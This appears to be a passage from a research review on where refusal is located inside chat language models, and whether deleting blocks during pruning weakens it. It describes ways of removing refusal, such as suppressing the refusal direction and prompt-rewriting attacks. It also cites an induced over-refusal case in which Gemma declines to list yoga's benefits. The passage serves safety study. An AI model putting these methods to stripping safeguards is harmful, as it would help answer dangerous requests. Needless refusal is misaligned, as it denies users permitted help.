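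For the defence, the researchers selected blocks 2–6 in Mistral 7B and 4–6 in Llama 2 7B as the critical blocks. These are earlier than most of the safety layers, although block 6 of Llama 2 is also a safety layer. The researchers chose how many blocks to select in each model, so the selections do not show where a band of critical blocks starts or ends.

The main difficulty is that early blocks also help a model understand what it reads, as Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge. They did not count incoherent answers as harmful, but a model could still write fluently after losing the part of a request's meaning that made it harmful. Removing a block therefore cannot show, on its own, whether the block detects harm or supplies information that later blocks use to detect it.

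Without added safety instructions, Mistral answered 64.8% of harmful prompts even with all its blocks in place. The researchers added a message telling it to be safe so that it would refuse reliably. Some of its critical blocks may therefore be the ones that process this message.

Their own comparison of internal vectors also places the change later than the removal test does. Harmful and harmless prompts had similar vectors in blocks 0–10, and the similarity dropped only from block 11 onwards. The two findings are compatible if the early blocks prepare information that later blocks use to separate the prompts. A block could then be essential to refusal even though harmful and harmless prompts still have similar vectors at its output.

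For the defence, Zhao, Li and colleagues retrained one block of Mistral 7B at a time to make the model refuse more reliably. An automated attack that rewrites harmful prompts succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 12% after they retrained block 4, 19% after block 13 and 78% after block 26. These results suggest that retraining a middle block strengthens refusal nearly as much as retraining an early one, while retraining a late block alone has little effect.

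### Copying weights from a safer model

*Localizing Safety Alignment* tests which weights can add refusal to a model that lacks it. The researchers used two pairs of models. The models in each pair share an architecture, but only one has had safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted refusals by hand.

The models in one pair belong to the Qwen family and have 28 blocks each; the safer of the two is RealSafe-R1-7B. The models in the other pair are based on Llama 3.1 8B and have 32 blocks each. The prompts came from AdvBench and from TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, two sets that match harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. Each cell below gives the number of refusals on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order, out of 30 harmful prompts per set.

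| Weights copied | Qwen-based pair | Llama-based pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention parts | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First half of the blocks | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the blocks | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

In every comparison, the MLPs transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention parts. In the Llama-based pair, nearly all the refusal that either half of the layers transferred came from the first half, while in the Qwen-based pair, the second half transferred at least as much as the first.

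The researchers then divided the MLPs into groups of four consecutive blocks. For each pair of models and each set of harmful prompts, they added one group at a time, always choosing the group that produced the most refusals. The first group chosen was blocks 8–11 in all six searches. These blocks are at a depth fraction of 0.29–0.39 in the Qwen-based pair and 0.25–0.34 in the Llama-based pair.

The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it may seem. In both searches that used SGXSTest, the first choice was a tie on refusals. Five of the seven groups in the Qwen-based pair produced three refusals each, and every group in the Llama-based pair produced none. The researchers broke the ties by counting other safe answers. Blocks 8–11 of the Llama-based pair produced only two refusals on one of the remaining prompt sets and one on the other. The models sampled their answers with some randomness,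 so differences of one or two refusals are weak evidence.

In a check with 100 harmful prompts, run only on the Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLPs produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention parts produced 8. The results for location were less clear. Blocks 8–11 again produced the most refusals of any group, with 13, but blocks 20–23 produced 11. Copying the second half of the model produced 44 refusals and copying the first half produced 24. This pair may have a small peak around blocks 8–11, but much of its refusal behavior lies in other blocks.

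The groups' effects were not additive. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen-based model refused 24 harmful prompts with six of the seven groups in place and 19 with all seven. In five of the six searches, adding a group reduced refusals at some point. A block's individual score therefore does not reliably predict what it contributes alongside other blocks.

Copying weights shows which weights are enough to introduce some refusal, but not which ones a safety-trained model needs to keep refusing. The test prompts were also ones that the safer model refused and the other model answered, which makes the difference between the models clearer but does not represent users' normal requests.

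### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the vectors themselves. They averaged the residual-stream vectors that a chat model produces on harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted:

r = average vector on harmful prompts − average vector on harmless prompts

If the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). Only the first number separates the two groups, so a prompt's first number shows how far it lies towards the harmful side. Vectors in real models have thousands of numbers, and the direction usually combines many of them.

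A difference between averages could be a side effect of refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction influences behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, with little change in most benchmark scores. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

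They calculated a candidate direction for every block and selected the one that worked best. The table lists the block each selected direction came from.

| Models | Source block / number of blocks | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15/24, 17/32, 23/40, 62/80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 20/32, 37/60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | 10/18, 14/28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
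| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 14/32, 26/40, 21/80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 12/32, 25/80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

Three of these models also appear in the safety-layers study, and in all three the refusal direction comes from a block at or near the end of the safety layers. It comes from block 14 in Llama 2 7B (safety layers 6–14), block 12 in Llama 3 8B (6–12) and block 10 in Gemma 2B (6–11). This is consistent with the safety layers building up a signal that is easiest to use once it is complete.

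Across all 13 models the location varies far more, from about a quarter of the way through the stack to more than three-quarters. The search left out the last fifth of the blocks, where directions can correspond simply to the words that open a refusal, such as "I", so it provides no evidence about those blocks. The source in Qwen 72B, block 62, is just inside the limit.

The model may first detect harm in a block before the source block, because each block adds to the residual stream and a signal that one block writes can remain available to many later ones. Arditi and colleagues found that the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the user's request, which suggests that they carry information from the request to the token where the answer begins.

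Arditi and colleagues also caution that they named the "refusal direction" for what it does. It might represent refusal, or something like harm or danger that then causes the refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether recognising harm and refusing are the same thing inside a model. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the end of the request and the start of the answer.

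Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. The vectors at the end of these requests mostly resembled those of other requests with the same harmfulness, while the vectors at the end of the template mostly resembled those of other requests that got the same response. The models seem to recognise harm first and form the refusal a few tokens later.

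The researchers then calculated a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless prompts could make a model refuse. In Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction worked best at block 9, causing refusals 94% of the time, and the refusal direction worked best at block 11, causing them every time. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.

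To find out what each direction does, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that considers a request harmful should therefore give the agreeable answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the models towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement of the request, and the refusal direction mainly pushed them towards refusing words.

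A model can also keep recognising harmful requests after it stops refusing them. When researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. If deleting blocks has a similar effect, a shortened model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

The evidence that models recognise the harm in requests they answer is stronger for some models than for others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector on harmful requests that each model had accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The two newer models may often fail to refuse because they don't recognise the harm, or the detector may be too simple to capture how they represent it.

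In their tests, Llama 3 8B refused 96% of harmful AdvBench prompts with its own chat template, but 59% without the template's closing tokens. Li, Yao and colleagues used one general-purpose template for all four models in the safety-layers study, so the layer bands they reported may partly reflect how the models refuse in an unfamiliar format.

### Evidence against a neat band

Several findings suggest that refusal involves a more complicated mechanism than a single band of safety layers feeding a single refusal direction, which would be easy to locate and protect.

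Refusal is linked to more than one direction in a model's activations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions from eleven sets of prompts, covering harmful requests as well as requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

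Adding any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on the refusal rate, and over-refusal rose along with refusal. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as an appeal to policy or a request for missing information. The simple account therefore still partly holds, since many directions seem to act on one shared control. But when the safety direction was suppressed, the model still refused several kinds of request unrelated to safety at rates of roughly 0.3–0.5, so that direction cannot account for every refusal.

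The refusal signal also comes from many parts of the model. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3 7B contributed to refusal at the token where the answer begins. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the measured effect, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. OLMo-3 is a weak test case because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one part of the study.

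In the same model, MLPs contributed 38% of what the blocks wrote at that token. This is compatible with their dominance in the weight-copying experiments, which measured something different. Only attention can move information from the request to the final token, so it will contribute a lot there in any model, but the weights that distinguish a safety-trained model from one without that training could still lie mostly in the MLPs.

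Late blocks also affect how far a model complies with harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, interfered with features related to harmful content at three depths of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 blocks. A judge model rated the answers' compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 5. The average rose by 0.05 after the intervention at block 9, by 0.85 at block 20 and by 0.75 at block 31.

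The intervention at block 31 also changed the wording of refusals, replacing first-person statements ("I cannot provide instructions") with warnings that the request was dangerous. It affected responses to requests for the model's own instructions, which the intervention at block 20 had barely changed. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that block 31 helps to produce the language of refusal in general. Their prompt sets contained only 10 to 20 items per category, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. If they are right, a model that loses late blocks could still refuse, but in wording that a list of refusal phrases would miss.

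The reported locations differ less within a single model family. The next table covers only Llama models with 32 blocks. The papers number blocks slightly differently, so a difference of one block means nothing.

| Evidence | Model | Blocks | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change when blocks are missing (Zhao, Li and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 4–6 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Prompts diverge and scaling changes refusal (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
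| Best refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 14 | 0.44 |
| Prompts diverge and scaling changes refusal (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Best harmfulness direction (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 9 | 0.28 |
| Best refusal direction (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 11 | 0.34 |
| Best refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 12 | 0.38 |
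| Copied MLPs transfer refusal (*Localizing Safety Alignment*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 |

Every entry lies in the first half of the stack. The order also makes sense, with the blocks that a model cannot lose coming first, the harmfulness direction working best a little later, and the refusal direction later still. According to Reblitz-Richardson, refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seems largely settled by block 16. Replacing the internal traces of a harmful request with those of a harmless one could still move the model away from refusal when done in earlier blocks, but no longer did so reliably at block 16.

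This agreement does not extend to other families. The same kind of replacement still affected OLMo-3 at the block where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. The Qwen and Yi models have their best refusal directions past the midpoint, and in the Qwen-based pair, the second half transferred more refusal than the first. The methods conflict even within Qwen, because Zhao, Huang and colleagues saw strong refusal signals in the early blocks of Qwen2 7B. The ranges found in Llama are therefore a poor guide to which blocks a developer can safely delete from these other models.

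Refusal is even harder to locate in models that reason in writing before they answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that the content of the written reasoning could turn a decision to comply into a refusal, and sometimes the reverse. The tests used at most ten requests in each direction. Such a model runs through all its layers once for every token of reasoning, so its refusal can form over many passes, and looking for it only at the end of the prompt may miss much of the process.

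## Why a block that looks redundant can still matter for refusal

Similarity metrics mostly pick late blocks for deletion, while most of the evidence from Llama models places refusal in early-to-middle blocks. But some published cuts include blocks from that early-to-middle range. Later blocks may matter too, because the refusal signal has to pass through them before it affects the answer.

### Where the cuts fall

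Dhoka and colleagues made the most relevant layer cuts, using Block Influence to prune four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Men and colleagues published cuts only for base models, so for Llama 2 7B the table below lists the base model's cut next to the chat model's safety layers.

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists three more cuts, each removing seven blocks from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's method, LoRP, groups blocks with similar vectors and deletes those most similar to the rest of their group. The paper compares LoRP with Shortened LLaMA and SLEB, which both delete the blocks whose removal raises perplexity least.

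| Model | What the blocks are | Blocks | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat | Safety layers | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Safety layers | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B pair | MLPs that transfer refusal | 8–11 of 32 | 0.25–0.34 |
| Qwen-based pair | MLPs that transfer refusal | 8–11 of 28 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | Block Influence cut | 12–13 of 16 | 0.75–0.81 |
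| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | Block Influence cut | 13–16 and 24–26 of 28 | 0.46–0.57 and 0.86–0.93 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, chat | Block Influence cut | 6 and 20–22 of 24 | 0.25 and 0.83–0.92 |
| OLMo 2 1B, chat | Block Influence cut | 8 and 13 of 16 | 0.50 and 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Block Influence cut | 21–29 of 32 | 0.66–0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRP cut | 10 and 22–27 of 32 | 0.31 and 0.69–0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SLEB cut | 10–12, 19 and 24–26 of 32 | 0.31–0.38, 0.59 and 0.75–0.81 |
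| Llama 3.1 8B | Shortened LLaMA cut | 8–12 and 25–26 of 32 | 0.25–0.38 and 0.78–0.81 |

Dhoka and colleagues removed 15 blocks. Only one, block 6 of SmolLM2, lies between relative depths of 0.19 and 0.44, the widest range of safety layers in a Llama model. But five blocks, four from Qwen2.5 and one from OLMo 2, fall within Gemma 2B's later range of 0.33–0.61. A later range is plausible for Qwen2.5 because the Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues studied have their best refusal directions past the midpoint.

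Li, Yao and colleagues did not study any of the four small models, so the comparison assumes that refusal sits at a similar depth fraction in models of different lengths. It might instead sit at similar block numbers. The weight-copying experiments in *Localizing Safety Alignment* can't distinguish these possibilities, because they selected blocks 8–11 in both a 28-block and a 32-block model, which are too close in length. If block number is what matters, refusal in a 16-block model would sit at depth fractions of 0.50–0.69, a range that includes block 8, which was removed from OLMo 2.

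The overlap between pruned blocks and blocks linked to refusal is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B. Shortened LLaMA, which selects blocks by perplexity, removes all of blocks 8–11, the group whose MLPs transferred the most refusal in a pair of models with the same architecture. LoRP, which selects by similarity, removes only one block from that range. A developer who uses perplexity instead of similarity may therefore remove more of the blocks linked to refusal.

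Yun and colleagues also found that similarity is spread widely across depth in Qwen models and is more local in Llama, OLMo and Mistral models. Accordingly, the blocks LoRP removes from Qwen3 8B are scattered (3, 11, 20 and 29–32 of 36). In such a model, a similarity metric is more likely to select early and middle blocks for removal.

### Two uses of cosine similarity

A block can barely change its input and still be where the vectors of harmful and harmless prompts start to diverge. The pruning literature and the safety-layers study both use cosine similarity, but on different pairs of vectors. Block Influence compares a token's vector before and after a block, while Li, Yao and colleagues compare the vectors of two different prompts after the same block.

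Suppose that a harmless prompt and a harmful one both reach a block as (10, 0, 0), and that later blocks use the second number to decide whether to refuse. Here are two invented blocks, with Block Influence averaged over the two prompts.

| Block | Harmless prompt leaves as | Harmful prompt leaves as | Block Influence | Angle between the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 2, 0) | 0.01 | 11.3° |
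| B | (10, 0, 10) | (10, 0, 10) | 0.29 | 0° |

A developer who ranks blocks by Block Influence deletes block A long before block B, even though only block A separates the two prompts and block B changes both in exactly the same way.

Some researchers read high similarity as a sign that a block does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels blocks "idle" when their similarity to the neighbouring block exceeds 95%. Yun and colleagues also use similarity to choose blocks, but note that two blocks with similar vectors may still do different jobs.

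Comparing benign and harmful prompts can change which parts of a model a pruning method keeps. The method in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), which removes parts of blocks rather than whole blocks, uses this comparison to identify and protect the parts important for safety. With the same amount of compute, the resulting models refused up to 50% more often than models pruned by a method without this protection.

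### How much change a low score permits

A block with a cosine of 0.98 scores only 0.02 on Block Influence and looks redundant, yet it turns the vector by 11.5 degrees. If the block's output is at right angles to its input, the size of the output as a share of the input is

√(1 / 0.98² − 1) ≈ 0.20

The block can therefore add a change perpendicular to the incoming vector and equal to 20% of that vector's length. If the refusal direction is also perpendicular to the incoming vector, the whole change can lie along the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.95, the threshold for an "idle" block, allows a perpendicular change of 33%.

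Whether a 20% change is large depends on what was there before. In the earlier example, where every block adds the same amount, the 26th block's entire output is a 20% change.

These figures are upper limits on how much refusal signal a low-scoring block could add, since most blocks' output presumably serves other purposes. The share that goes to refusal has to be measured, and the accumulated stream may be a poor place to measure it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) estimated a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in two ways, from the attention output and from the accumulated stream. Only the direction estimated from the attention output worked as a defence against harmful requests. When the researchers kept the direction fixed, applying it to the stream instead of the attention output made no clear difference. The difference therefore came from the estimate,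 which suggests that accumulated vectors, the kind Block Influence compares, obscure what a single block contributes.

### Averaging over the calibration text

Block Influence is also an average over all the tokens in the calibration text, so a block that matters on only a few of them can get a low score. For example, a block that changes a few harmful tokens a great deal could get the same score as one that changes every token slightly.

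| Block | Cosine on ordinary tokens (99% of the text) | Cosine on harmful tokens (1%) | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0200 |

A developer deletes block C first, although it turns the vectors of harmful tokens by 60 degrees. The deletion order reverses only if harmful tokens make up more than about 2% of the text. Harmful requests are unlikely to make up that much of a book collection such as PG19.

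Of the 126 calibration examples Dhoka and colleagues used, 21 came from a safety set that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Lack of exposure to harmful text therefore cannot fully explain the cuts they made, and adding harmful requests to the calibration text may not be a sufficient remedy.

But the averaging problem can persist within a harmful text. Much of the evidence on refusal comes from the token where the answer begins, and Dhoka and colleagues split their text into pieces of 256 tokens. If block C made its large change only at that token, its Block Influence would be about 0.012, well below block D's, even if every piece contained a harmful request. Angular distance avoids this averaging because it uses only the last token of each text, but the last token of a web page is not where a chat model starts to answer a request.

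Similarity rankings also tend to stay the same whatever text is used to compute them. Yun and colleagues found that LoRP selected the same blocks in Llama 3.1 8B when they varied the number of samples from 32 to 512, changed the samples' length, and replaced web text with Wikipedia. This stability is normally an advantage because the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of text. It would be a drawback if it meant that the metric also failed to reflect differences between harmful and ordinary prompts. These tests don't show whether this happens, because both text sources were ordinary prose.

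Cosine similarity may be more informative when both the text and the token suit the task. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) computed it at the last token of mathematics and coding examples, in three Llama models and Mistral 7B. Blocks with lower similarity had clearly higher Fisher scores, which estimate how sensitive a model's performance on the task is to small changes in a block's weights. The study used this to choose blocks for further training, not to delete them. Still, it suggests that when similarity misjudges a block's importance, the choice of text and token may be more responsible than the cosine measure itself. For refusal, the equivalent would be to compute similarity on harmful requests at the token where the answer begins.

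### When low-scoring blocks turn out to matter

The invented blocks above show what is possible in principle, and *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* proves a stronger result. For any score above zero, however small, and any set of distinct texts with correct labels, the proof constructs a transformer that labels every text correctly and in which one middle block has exactly that score, the lowest in the model. Removing that block makes the transformer get every label wrong.

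In the construction, later blocks amplify the small change that the low-scoring block makes, an effect the paper compares to a snowball. Other blocks get higher scores because they make large changes to parts of the vector that have no effect on the label, as block B did.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the residual-stream dimensions carried most of the refusal signal's influence in four chat models. Changes to the other half could raise a block's score with little effect on refusal.

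Such a proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way, so *Rethinking Layer Relevance* also removed single blocks from three of them. Block 16 of OLMo had a low score, which would normally mark it for deletion. Removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduced accuracy on a set of science questions to chance level.

The link between a block's score and the damage from removing it was moderate in Pythia (absolute correlation 0.46), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). These figures leave out the first two and last two blocks, which are plainly important and easy to identify. The paper also reports that cosine similarity gave a block the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but a random order of 28 blocks would be wrong about 96% of the time. It is more informative that 53.6% of the ranks were wrong by a substantial margin.

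The effect of removing a block also depended heavily on the task. Removing block 14 from OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing block 23 from Mistral raised its mathematics accuracy by about 25% and lowered its coding accuracy by about 6%. Similarity scores hardly varied across these datasets.

None of the ten datasets tests refusal, so these results support the general argument but do not show that any low-scoring block matters for refusal. The scores still have some value, since Men and colleagues found that removing blocks with higher Block Influence tended to raise perplexity more. They are also quick to compute, which helps explain why developers keep using them. Pruning a quarter of Llama 3 8B took about nine minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with the accuracy-based method that *Rethinking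 Layer Relevance* proposes.

### Writers and readers of the refusal signal

Deleting a block can weaken refusal if the block writes the refusal signal, meaning that it adds to the residual stream along the refusal direction. Refusal also depends on later blocks that read this signal and turn it into the words of a refusal. A single block can do both. If a cut keeps every block that writes the signal but removes blocks that read it, the shortened model would still recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway.

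Li, Yao and colleagues copied the second half of the blocks from the Llama 3 8B chat model into its pretrained version. The resulting model gave more logical answers but showed no ability to refuse, which fits the idea that late blocks need a signal from earlier ones.

The results of *Localizing Safety Alignment* suggest that, at least in Llama, the later blocks that turn an earlier signal into a refusal need no safety training of their own. In its Llama-based pair, copying only the first half of the blocks from the safety-trained model was enough to produce refusals, although the whole second half came from the model without safety training. The later blocks may therefore be ordinary blocks that help the model put any decision into words, in which case a search for safety-specific weights would not find them. The number of refusals varied widely between prompt sets, so these blocks did not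 work equally well on all of them.

Some evidence suggests that late blocks also help produce refusals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied refusal across languages in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Earlier blocks detected harm, but the refusal formed in late blocks and as the model generated its answer. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova linked the wording of refusals to block 31 of 42, a depth fraction of 0.74. Most of the cuts in the table above remove blocks near that depth.

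*C-ΔΘ* (2026) associates refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with MLP weights that cluster in blocks 1–6 and in the last block, 31, with few in the middle. This is hard to reconcile with the weight-copying experiments on the same architecture, in which blocks 8–11 were important. If *C-ΔΘ* is right, all the Llama 3.1 8B cuts in the table miss both clusters, including the one that removes blocks 8–12.

Removing a block can affect refusal even if the block neither writes nor reads the refusal signal, because later blocks then receive inputs that did not occur in training. Each block rescales its input, so a block that reads the signal receives it roughly as a share of the stream's total length. Suppose such a block triggers a refusal when this share exceeds 0.08, and a cut shortens the stream from 20 to 16 without changing the signal. A signal of length 1.4 would then go from a share of 0.07 to 0.0875,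 triggering a refusal that did not occur before the cut.

| Prompt | Signal | Share in the full model | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Harmless but alarming | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.0875 |

The full model refuses only the harmful prompt, and the shortened model refuses both. If the cut also removed half the signal, the shares would fall to about 0.06 and 0.04, and the model would refuse neither. A cut can therefore cause either over-refusal or a loss of refusal, and the refusal gap falls to zero in both cases.

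Blocks can also work against each other. Siu and colleagues found that the MLPs of two blocks in Qwen3 4B push the residual stream away from the refusal direction. In the Qwen-based model pair from *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying only block 8's MLP produced 6 refusals on 30 AdvBench prompts, copying only block 9's produced 5, and copying both produced 2. Counts this small are uncertain, but the two blocks together also did worse than block 8 alone on the other two prompt sets.

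### Reasons refusal might survive

The residual stream partly protects refusal, because it can carry an early signal past the deleted blocks. Siu and colleagues found that in both Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small 3.2, a single early attention component contributed more to the refusal signal than many later components did. Its contribution was still nearly intact 7 to 10 blocks later, so deleting some of the blocks in between would not remove it.

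Many parts of a model also contribute to the refusal signal. In each of the four models that Siu and colleagues studied, a set of 10 to 13 attention and MLP parts had at least 88% of the signal's full influence on refusal. These parts supplied only 50–63% of the signal, and many small contributions made up the rest. In Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small 3.2, the parts outside the set still had some influence. Removing one block might therefore weaken the signal without pushing it below the level at which the model refuses.

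All the parts in these sets lie in roughly the first half of their models. The search could not have found later ones, because it covered only the parts before the block where the refusal direction was most effective. Still, the positions of the known parts suggest that a typical cut to the late layers would leave most of them in place.

Reasoning models may be even more robust. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that accounts for refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, and describes refusal as spread across the model.

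*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives the main reason to doubt that the stream always carries the signal forward. When the researchers added a harmfulness signal at block 10, refusal words became about 5.5 times as likely, judged by the vector at that block. The effect faded within about two blocks, and by block 18 refusal was no more likely than without the signal. An artificial signal may fade faster than a natural one, which arrives with many related changes to the stream. The same signal did produce refusals when the researchers kept adding it while the model generated its answer. In this model, later blocks do not simply pass on what an early block has written, so deleting them could affect refusal considerably.

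### Predictions that measurements can test

These accounts make different predictions about two cuts of equal size in the same chat model, one that removes layers after the refusal band and one that removes layers within it.

| Account | Cut after the band | Cut through the band |
|---|---|---|
| The band does the work and later blocks only pass the signal on | Refusal gap holds | Refusal gap shrinks |
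| Later blocks must read the signal | Gap shrinks, but the model still recognises harm | Gap shrinks |
| Many blocks write similar signals | Gap holds unless the cut is large | Gap holds unless the cut is large |
| Deleting blocks damages the model in general | Gap shrinks along with other abilities | Gap shrinks along with other abilities |

Refusal rates alone cannot separate all four. A probe on the shortened model's vectors can show whether it still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, as it should if only the readers are missing. General ability also needs to be measured, because deleting early layers tends to do more damage of every kind. If a cut through the band destroys refusal along with the model's other abilities, the result is little evidence about the band's role in refusal. A fairer comparison would match the two cuts by how much they reduce general ability, or include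 a third cut just before the band.

Shortened LLaMA and LoRP each remove seven blocks from Llama 3.1 8B, but five of Shortened LLaMA's are at depths where the closely related Llama 3 8B has its safety layers, compared with one of LoRP's. Yun and colleagues found that Shortened LLaMA gave better perplexity (18.6 against 42.0), while LoRP gave better average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests (57.2% against 49.4%). They did not measure refusal. If the safety layers matter most, Shortened LLaMA's cut should reduce refusal in the chat version of the model more than LoRP's, despite its better perplexity. If *C-ΔΘ* is right about where the important weights are, the two cuts should differ much less in their effect on refusal.

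The loss might also differ between kinds of request. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful content and deflects questions about itself through two separate mechanisms, with no shared final mechanism. Removing a block could damage one and spare the other, and a test of only harmful instructions, such as AdvBench, would not reveal the difference.

Llama 3.2 1B is the simplest test among the models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned. It lost only blocks 12 and 13, at a relative depth of 0.75–0.81, well past the safety layers that researchers have found in any Llama model. If removing blocks outside the safety layers leaves refusal intact, this model should refuse harmful requests about as often as it did before pruning. SmolLM2 lost a block at 0.25 as well as three late ones, so its refusal rate should fall more than Llama's, although a larger drop could also come from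 losing a slightly larger share of its blocks.

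## Refusal rates measured after blocks are deleted or merged

Few researchers have measured refusal after removing whole blocks from a chat model. Dhoka and colleagues did so for four small models, and *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two shortened versions of Llama 3 8B. Refusal of harmful requests got worse in all six shortened models. It is much less certain how often the models gave real help with those requests, because a damaged model can also produce broken text, which the usual scoring methods classify in different ways.

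### Four small chat models

Dhoka and colleagues gave each model 100 unsafe and 100 benign XSTest prompts, before and after deleting the blocks with the lowest Block Influence. Deleting these blocks lowered every model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts, from 66–97% in the original models to 29–51% in the pruned models before any healing.

The balanced score, which combines refusal of unsafe prompts with compliance on benign ones, also fell in every model. The values after pruning are calculated from the published proportions and may be off by about 0.01.

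| Model | Blocks removed | Balanced score | Refusal gap | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.26 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.73 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.17 | 37% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.48 → 0.14 | 29% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.45 | 64% |

The balanced scores alone make the damage look mild. Llama kept 75% of its score, but a version of Llama that never refused anything would still score 0.5 and so keep 60%. The paper therefore also reports a chance-corrected figure:

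(score after − 0.5) / (score before − 0.5)

For Llama this is 0.13 / 0.33, or 39%. The same share of the refusal gap remains after pruning, because the gap is twice the distance between the balanced score and 0.5.

After pruning, no model refused more than 51% of unsafe prompts. OLMo's refusal rate was about 45 percentage points higher on unsafe prompts than on benign ones, so it must have refused roughly 45–51% of the unsafe prompts and at most about 6% of the benign ones. Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell from 97% to at most 51% on unsafe prompts, and from 51% to between 12% and 34% on benign ones. A developer who looked only at over-refusal would conclude that pruning had improved Qwen2.5.

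Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the drop. In the hand-labelled sample, 94% of the answers that the phrase list marked as refusals were refusals, and the list caught 88% of all refusals. If those rates hold for the pruned models, a measured refusal rate of 51% corresponds to a true rate of about 54%. The sample included answers from pruned models, but the paper reports only the overall accuracy. If pruning had left Qwen2.5's refusal rate unchanged, the list would have to miss about half of the pruned model's refusals to produce the measured drop.

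### Refusal compared with other abilities

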